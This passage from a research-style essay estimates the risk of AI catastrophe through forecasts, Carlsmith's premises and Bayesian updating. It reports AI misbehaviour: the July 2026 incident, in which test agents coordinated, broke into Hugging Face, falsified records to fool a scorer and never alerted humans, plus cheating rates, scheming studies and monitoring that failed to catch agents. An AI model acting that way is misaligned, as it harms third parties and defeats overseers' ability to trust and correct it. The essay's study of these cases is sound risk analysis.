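| Human timings make it 2.3 times too high | 12 hours | 3.6 months | 14 months |
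| Growth returns to its older pace | 27 hours | 7 months | 18 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, METR's pace | 2 hours | 3.6 months | 23 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, older pace | 2 hours | 7 months | 45 months |

Starting from two hours instead of 27 delays the projected date by just over a year at the pace of growth METR reports. Errors in the starting point therefore have a limited effect on the date, which depends mostly on whether growth continues.

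### How well such forecasts have done

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress over the coming year, and 421 took part. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened.

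| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
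| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially given how far several scores rose. Many participants also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, so participants judged their own uncertainty fairly well. The FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high after it.

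Forecasts about the wider world were worse. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the right answer, and the median forecast was about half the true figure. Participants also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Extrapolating one year ahead seems to work well for test scores, but less well for their consequences. Participants who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

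People outside this enthusiastic group have tended to expect too little progress, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did for AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about time horizons in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

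Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means one doubling every seven months, the pace METR reported in March 2025. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would instead reach about 7.5 hours by the end of December. The experts may have used the old trend or expected a slowdown. Either way, one new model accounted for most of the growth they had forecast for the rest of the year.

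Their longer forecasts imply a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance that the horizon at 80% success would reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave an even chance that it would do so by 2028. Even at the old pace, the horizon would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027. The measurements so far do not support a slowdown that large, though experts may have good reasons to expect progress to slow.

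### Counting the years of failure

Before there were time horizons to extrapolate, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive from little more than the fact that researchers had been trying and failing to build it since 1956 (*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, 2021). Open Philanthropy's introduction to the work defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

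As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, the model treats AGI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession does this too, but it starts with a 50% chance for the first trial, which is absurd for AI research in 1956. Davidson chose a more reasonable starting chance by considering other ambitious goals in science and technology. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance in the next year is

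1 / (*N* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2, so the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 2. If that chance is instead 1 in 300, it falls to 1 in 370, or 0.27%, after 70 years of failure, and the chance of success over the next ten years is 2.6%. Seventy failures hardly change a low initial estimate, because someone who thought success unlikely in any one year should expect a long run of failures.

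A trial can be a year, a fixed amount of research effort, or a fixed amount of computing power. Research effort and computing power have grown so quickly that, under either of those definitions, a recent decade may contain more trials than all the earlier ones together. Taking such choices into account, Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 (plausible values from 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

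In Wave 8, by contrast, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, most likely around 2050. The panel's definition was somewhat easier to meet, since it covered only non-physical jobs and let the AI cost up to five times as much as a person. Setting that difference aside, moving from Davidson's 20% to 80% takes a likelihood ratio of 16. Davidson deliberately left out the details of how AI works, so his figure is a starting point to adjust with evidence such as METR's. Since 2021, models have gone from doing tasks that take people seconds to doing tasks that take them hours. That progress would be surprising if AGI were still centuries away, so a ratio of 16 does not look excessive.

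### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake on the future of the economy, so their behaviour may reveal when they expect very powerful AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it would show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In both cases borrowers would have to offer savers more. In a textbook model, the real interest rate is roughly

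impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth rate

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds eight percentage points to the interest rate, and a 3% yearly chance of extinction adds three.

In early 2023, when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either very powerful AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new products as well as more of the old ones. If AI might lead to treatments that add decades of healthy life, for example, people could have a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down.

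Interest rates in early 2023 are modest evidence that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy soon, but they predate nearly all the growth in METR's data. Higher rates would not be strong evidence of a threat from unfriendly AI, since expecting prosperity from AI and expecting disaster both raise them.

### Capability is only one of the premises

Faster progress raises the estimated risk for anyone who already thinks capable AI is dangerous, but they need other evidence for that belief. A model that can do a month of programming would get the same score on METR's tasks whether it would later serve people or turn against them, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1, however steep the trend becomes. METR's reviewers find more relevant evidence when they discover a run in which a model cheated, because it shows what the model did when it could score well without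 doing the task as intended.

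## The behaviour of existing AI systems

AI systems can earn a good score without doing what their designers wanted, which is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking. Researchers had collected more than 70 examples by October 2023. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, written for AI Impacts that month, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, but no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world.

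OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race. It drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. Hospitals used a system with a more serious, though still not catastrophic, fault. It predicted patients' future costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, the system rated Black patients as less sick than White patients even when the Black patients had more chronic illnesses.

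The evidence on other kinds of bad goals was weaker. Researchers trained one agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It may have learned the wrong goal, or only a habit of heading up and right. Language models had also written that they would like to gain resources or avoid shutdown, but they could have been imitating their training text. For power-seeking, Hadshar relied mainly on theory, including proofs that, under certain assumptions, keeping options open is useful for most goals.

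Hadshar offered two explanations for the missing evidence. AI systems might not seek power, or the systems of 2023 might not have pursued goals consistently enough to show it. Under either explanation, researchers would have found nothing, which is the same difficulty as with the 70 years without a catastrophe. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk, none of them sceptical of it, and several said that examples were only a small part of their reasons for concern. More evidence has become available in the three years since.

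### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

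The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

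OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers to the test, while METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. METR's automated analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found interest in the scoring in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so the two accounts are closer than they look. The attack was unnecessary, because the agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, and OpenAI was not checking how they had got them, although the agents expected it to.

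The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some agents falsified records of their own actions in small trials to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide anything from people.

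Whether this counts as the power-seeking that Hadshar could not find depends on the definition. Hadshar's review follows Joe Carlsmith in defining power-seeking as active efforts to gain and keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. Collecting other people's passwords and taking control of a company's servers fits that fairly well. The agents also did this as a means to an unrelated end, a pass mark, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. But they showed no sign of planning for lasting control. Many agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, which does not look much like the self-preservation that the thesis also predicts.

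An unusual weakness of METR's account is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, read most of the transcripts because they were so long. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, and the agreed questions did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

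### How often models cheat

A single incident gives little idea of how common such behaviour is. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, began publishing its own measurements on 1 December. One of its tests puts AI agents in 25 scenarios and records how often they exploit a loophole to get a good result without doing the task. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies, but it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

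iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates in the table's second column. The last column assumes that a model meets ten such opportunities and that each is independent of the others.

| Model | Rate of cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
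| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, a model that had 100 opportunities to cheat would have a 55% chance of doing so at least once. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents have such opportunities many times a day.

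The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so capability alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are among the most capable and cheat the least. Gray Swan thinks models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without doing the work, and developers can presumably train the habit out again. But a low rate in 25 scenarios may not carry over to conditions like those in July. OpenAI found that its agents became more likely to join the others the longer they worked, and some worked for days.

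UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has measured cheating by AI models that were not prompted to cheat in its tests. It counts as cheating any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task. Another AI model reviews the records and probably misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures as minimums.

### From misbehaviour to a probability

Suppose someone gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before seeing this evidence. If misbehaviour of this kind is 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds become 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. If it is nine times as likely, they become 9 to 19, or about 32%. The table gives made-up probabilities that would produce each ratio.

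| | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misbehaviour by now if a catastrophe is coming | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of misbehaviour by now if not | 60% | 10% |
| Overall chance of misbehaviour, judged in advance | 61.5% | 14% |
| Estimate of catastrophe after seeing misbehaviour | 7.3% | 32% |
| Estimate if none had appeared | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The dispute is over the ratio, and the table's third row limits what a person can consistently believe about it. A ratio of nine means that misbehaviour had at most a one-in-nine chance of appearing in a world with no catastrophe ahead. Someone who started at 5% can then have given it an overall chance of at most

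0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/9 = 15.6%

People who were confident that AI systems would misbehave cannot treat the misbehaviour as strong new evidence, because they had already allowed for it in their 5% estimate. Those who thought it would not happen have the most to revise.

### Reasons for a high ratio

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues, whom Hadshar quotes, wrote that reward hacking was likely to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Later experiments supported this prediction. When researchers gave agents a faulty goal, the more capable agents strayed further from what people wanted, sometimes quite suddenly.

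OpenAI's investigation adds evidence about the cause. The company's training records showed that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the July incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Unauthorised probing of computer systems also increased during at least one of the runs. People worried about unfriendly AI had already described how training could reinforce unwanted behaviour by rewarding it.

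A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the rival view predicted something else. In Field's survey, one cluster of respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own. Such a tool should not respond to an impossible task by breaking into another company, so the incident is strong evidence against the simplest version of their view. It is weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe is coming, because an engineer who has never worried about extinction would also expect a system trained on faulty tests to exploit the faults.

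The July incident also happened outside the laboratory, on real systems that nobody had asked the agents to attack. For several days the agents got past the security of two technology companies, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. This bears on the last of the three claims behind the threat, that AI systems may be able to prevail when their goals conflict with people's. However, prevailing for a few days over people who have not noticed falls far short of prevailing over people who are fighting back.

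### Reasons for a low ratio

A year before the incident, researchers at UK AISI examined the evidence for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not share. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such stories persuaded many scientists that apes could use language.

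Research on ape language collapsed after Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded and statistically analysed all the signing of his own chimpanzee, Nim. Trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Researchers in the field had wanted a particular result, relied on striking anecdotes and never asked how often the same signs would occur by chance.

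Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on scheming. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. One study reported that models can deliberately underperform on tests, but the models had been told to give wrong answers, so the result may only show that they follow instructions. In another, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after the experimenters had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal.

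They also think that menacing stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Nobody will be alarmed if a model told to recommend one dessert learns that another is better and wavers between the two, but the same wavering looks like resistance to human control if the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down. Words such as "pretending" and "willing" add to this impression. Some of the apparent lies may be mistakes. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one.

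These are good reasons to discount much of the early evidence, though not all of it. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a chess study for counting some merely unexpected moves as cheating, but they accept that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

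Most of their objections do not apply to the July incident. Nobody designed it to tempt the agents, the evidence includes more than 70,000 messages and files, and Hugging Face detected the break-in independently. The comparison with an actor playing a gangster also works less well, because these agents broke into a real company.

Some of the objections still apply. The agents had been told to hack something, though not Hugging Face, and they may have taken messages from other agents as further instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to work together. METR quotes reasoning in which agents write about "peers" and "sacrifice". People could easily read loyalty into these words, much as they read a sentence into Nim's signs.

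Another argument for a low ratio is that developers find faults and fix them. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. It also says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. In early experiments with the set-up that customers use, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than 100-fold. If developers can always fix faults in time, misbehaviour should appear about as often in safe worlds as in dangerous ones, and the ratio would be close to 1.

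This has two problems. First, developers can only fix what they notice, and OpenAI found some of the cheating in its training records only when it searched them after the incident. Second, OpenAI wants to keep two of the three conditions it blames. It describes persistence as crucial for complex work, and it trains its models to communicate with one another.

Routine cheating on tests probably deserves a ratio only a little above 1. The July incident deserves a higher one, but a fair assessment also has to count its reassuring features. Suppose a break-in like this is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and that, given such a break-in, the agents' lack of interest in deceiving people is only half as likely in that world. The combined ratio is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which raises a 5% probability of catastrophe to about 7%. Counting only the break-in would raise it to about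 14%. The 3 and the 0.5 are guesses, but a ratio of nine would require believing that such an incident hardly ever happens in worlds that turn out well, which is hard to defend given the ordinary explanations for it.

### From lack of harm to safety

Other people instead take the lack of serious harm so far as a sign that AI systems are safe. Anthropic has tried to support such a conclusion about its own models in detail. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company's 186-page risk report of August 2026 treats misalignment separately from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains.

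A clean test result is more reassuring if the test was likely to expose a model with dangerous goals. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having such goals, and the test never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 0.5% if the test would expose dangerous goals nine times in ten, to 2.6% if it would expose them half the time, and to 4.5% if it would expose them one time in ten.

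The months before the Hugging Face break-in are a reason not to assume that most misbehaviour by AI systems is detected. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, staff who had traced suspicious activity to the hacking test advised that there was no need to stop it. None of this was on the public record at the end of June. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

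Sceptics who consider bad behaviour in contrived experiments weak evidence must, to be consistent, say the same of good behaviour. Good behaviour would be even weaker evidence if models acted differently whenever they recognised a test. Models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations much better than chance, though Summerfield and colleagues object that this does not show a model knows when it is being tested itself.

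The lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about the models' goals, because a model too weak to cause one will not do so whatever its goals are. A model's limited ability is a good reason to expect no catastrophe from it, but no reassurance about much more capable models. For those, a company would need evidence that its safeguards work against a model trying to get around them, or that the model has no goals that would make it try.

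## Building an estimate from separate premises

The behaviour of existing AI systems bears on only part of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. A forecaster can assess the parts separately by splitting the argument into premises, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) did this for AI systems that seek power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and other forecasters have since assigned their own probabilities to his premises.

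### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans, carry them out, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise | What it means | Probability | All premises so far |
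|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
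| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six are true is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without human extinction. His 5% is therefore not directly comparable with the 3% and 0.38% that the two groups in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10% in a short note that gave no new figures for the premises.

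### Which premises have evidence behind them

The first premise has the most evidence behind it. Carlsmith based his 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, drawing on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. METR's time horizon has since grown from under an hour to 27 hours, which is a good reason to assign a higher probability today.

The evidence on incentives to build systems that plan and understand their situation comes from what companies build and sell. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do the work instead. That doubt looks weaker now that companies sell agents that work alone for hours.

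Tests of existing systems provide evidence about how difficult alignment is, as does the comparison with evolution, though less directly. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power in any situation. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it will encounter, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a great deal. He also expected ordinary testing to catch many faults, unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. Gray Swan's results give this view some support, since one very capable model cheated in only 0.8% of runs. The July break-in is evidence against it, because OpenAI had not foreseen the conditions its agents encountered.

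Evidence about high-impact failures comes from smaller ones. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith expected quite a few smaller incidents before a failure that large, which would give companies and governments warning and a motive to act. He still gave this premise a 65% probability, because many developers would each decide whether to go ahead, and the least careful might do so despite the warnings. How developers and governments respond to incidents like the one in July is direct evidence on this point, though they may respond much more weakly to an incident that cost far less than a trillion dollars.

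The premise of disempowerment has almost no evidence behind it. No AI system has taken lasting control of even a town, so there are no small cases to extrapolate from. People can point to the large animals that died out as humans spread, or to technologies that humanity has held back from, such as human cloning. Carlsmith thought that people might well contain a series of worsening failures, but that they might not if capabilities rose too fast or if some systems behaved well for years while waiting for a better opportunity. His 40% is a judgement about which of these stories is more convincing.

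The last premise is mostly a question of value. Someone who thinks that AI systems might create a good future without human control could agree with Carlsmith about every fact and still reject this premise.

### How far the total moves

Small disagreements multiply just as the probabilities do. The table changes two or three of Carlsmith's inputs at a time.

| Inputs | Total |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's own | 5.1% |
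| Timelines and incentives at 95% | 8.9% |
| Alignment difficulty, failures and disempowerment each 20 points higher | 15% |
| Alignment difficulty, failures and disempowerment each 20 points lower | 0.9% |
| Timelines and incentives at 95%, disempowerment at 10% | 2.2% |

Even assigning 100% to the premises about timelines and incentives would raise the total only to 9.9%. Carlsmith's later estimate was above 10%, so he must also have become more worried about one of the other premises, or about scenarios that the six premises don't cover. In the table's last row, a lower guess for disempowerment more than offsets the most that evidence on AI progress and incentives could add.

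When Carlsmith entered low and high values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He acknowledged that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

### The superforecasters' version

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one took part, ten of whom counted as AI experts. They first answered alone, in September 2022. Later they questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own judgements, and everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith discusses the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

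| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' first medians | Final medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

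The superforecasters gave dangerous systems a higher chance of existing than Carlsmith did. Their final medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the other three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected people to build systems that are hard to align but keep control of them anyway, much as the sceptics did in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

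The last two rows are inconsistent. Between the first round and the last, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall probability rose from 0.3% to 1%. Part of the explanation is that multiplying medians from different people does not give any one person's view, and the two rounds did not include exactly the same people. But some individuals were inconsistent too. One AI expert's six answers in the first round multiply to 0.4%, but that expert put the overall probability at 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but their overall answer was 5%. Either these two did not believe their answers to the six questions, or their overall estimates included disasters that the six premises leave out.

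On separate questions, their final medians were a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it leads to an existential catastrophe by 2200. The later deadline explains some of the difference from 1%. It is harder to see why they rated APS systems twice as likely by 2070 as general intelligence, though Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ.

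He lowered his own estimate somewhat in response, reasoning that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident. He did not lower it further because the written reviews had not persuaded him, superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He was least willing to defer on the last premise, because skill at forecasting does not especially qualify someone to judge ethical questions. Replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement would remain.

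Good forecasters do not always give low estimates after reading the report. Samotsvety, the group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, discussed the report section by section over several weeks. Some of its members joined through social connections, so the group leans slightly towards effective altruism.

### Too many steps, or too few routes

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that a long chain of premises lowers the final estimate whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to write down probabilities near 100%. If someone believes each of six steps is 95% likely, the whole chain has a 74% chance, but rounding each step down to 80% reduces that to 26%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the time AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, testing has failed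 and so have the responses to earlier warnings. Anyone who pictures today's world when judging what would happen next will probably underestimate the chance of disempowerment.

Carlsmith responded to this problem by trying a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He says this is only mildly reassuring, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. In a reply to a reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things would have to happen for it to be true.

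Multiplying premises can also bias the estimate upward. Suppose a forecaster lists six things that must go right for humanity to stay in control and gives each a 90% chance. The product is 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, even though each answer sounded optimistic. Both lists are valid in principle, so a forecaster who gets 5% from one and 47% from the other has learned that at least some of the answers were careless.

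A separate objection is that the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or scientists might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith agrees that this makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. He leaves out disasters in which people use obedient AI to do harm, but those would not involve unfriendly AI.

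Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add up two routes instead of following one:

P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that machines able to do all economically valuable work arrive, and *p*₂ is the chance that they then take over the most important decisions, perhaps because people hand these over to keep up with competitors. *p*₃ is the chance that the machines' goals are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ is the chance that, if the goals are right at first, nobody can correct them when they drift or when circumstances change. With every input at 50%, the route through wrong initial goals contributes 12.5% and the route through later failure to correct them contributes 6.25%, so counting only the first would miss a third of the total.

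The formula is a useful reminder that AI could become dangerous after a good start, but it is not evidence for any particular probability of doom. Growiec and Prettner chose inputs to match the published opinions of well-known people, and got results from 0.01% to 95%. They also assume that a takeover by machines with the wrong goals always ends in doom, which leaves out the chance that people regain control. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about that chance.

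### One survey, four answers

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates argues that forecasters have overlooked how uncertain each premise is. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that somebody had invented artificial general intelligence. A computer then picked one person's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a study of why humanity sees no alien civilisations.

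| Method | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average of people's direct answers | 23.2% |
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of the 5,000 results | 1.6% |

The geometric mean is so low because a single low answer makes the whole product low. If one of the six draws is 5%, the product cannot exceed 5%, because none of the others can be above 100%. Bates puts the best estimate at 1.6%.

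The choice of average matters here as it did in Freitas-Groff's comparisons, where it made the difference between 0.03% and 4%. The arithmetic mean is the right one if each result is a possibility weighted by its probability, and Bates does describe the results as worlds that humanity might be living in. About 5% of them have a risk of 50% or more, and those alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 percentage points to the total, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%. A geometric mean is easier to defend for pooling several people's opinions about one event, and its supporters say it has done well on ordinary forecasting questions. But the 5,000 results are not opinions that anyone held. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that a misaligned system would be hard to stop, and drawing the two answers from different people breaks that connection. Bates acknowledges that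 the method fails when answers are correlated. The geometric mean rises to 2.3% if each respondent's six answers stay together, and to about 7% if the most extreme answers are removed from the simulation.

The essay's discussion of the spread is more useful. Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, so a minority of very high ones produces most of the 9.7%. If those results reflect real uncertainty about how hard the problem is, finding out how hard it is would be very valuable, because a 1% risk and a 50% risk call for different precautions.

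### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every total so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of disaster *if the argument is correct*. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

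The second part hardly matters when the calculated risk is moderate. If Carlsmith's argument has a 20% chance of being badly flawed, and the risk would then be 2%, his 5% becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.4%. It matters enormously for very small risks. One superforecaster in the Good Judgment review arrived at an overall probability of 0.000002%, or 1 in 50 million, mainly by giving high-impact failures a chance of 1 in 100,000. Suppose that reasoning has a 95% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 2% if it is not:

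0.95 × 0.00000002 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

The answer is now 0.1%, 50,000 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. To keep the total below one in a million without changing the 2%, the forecaster would need to be sure that the chance of a serious flaw was under 1 in 20,000.

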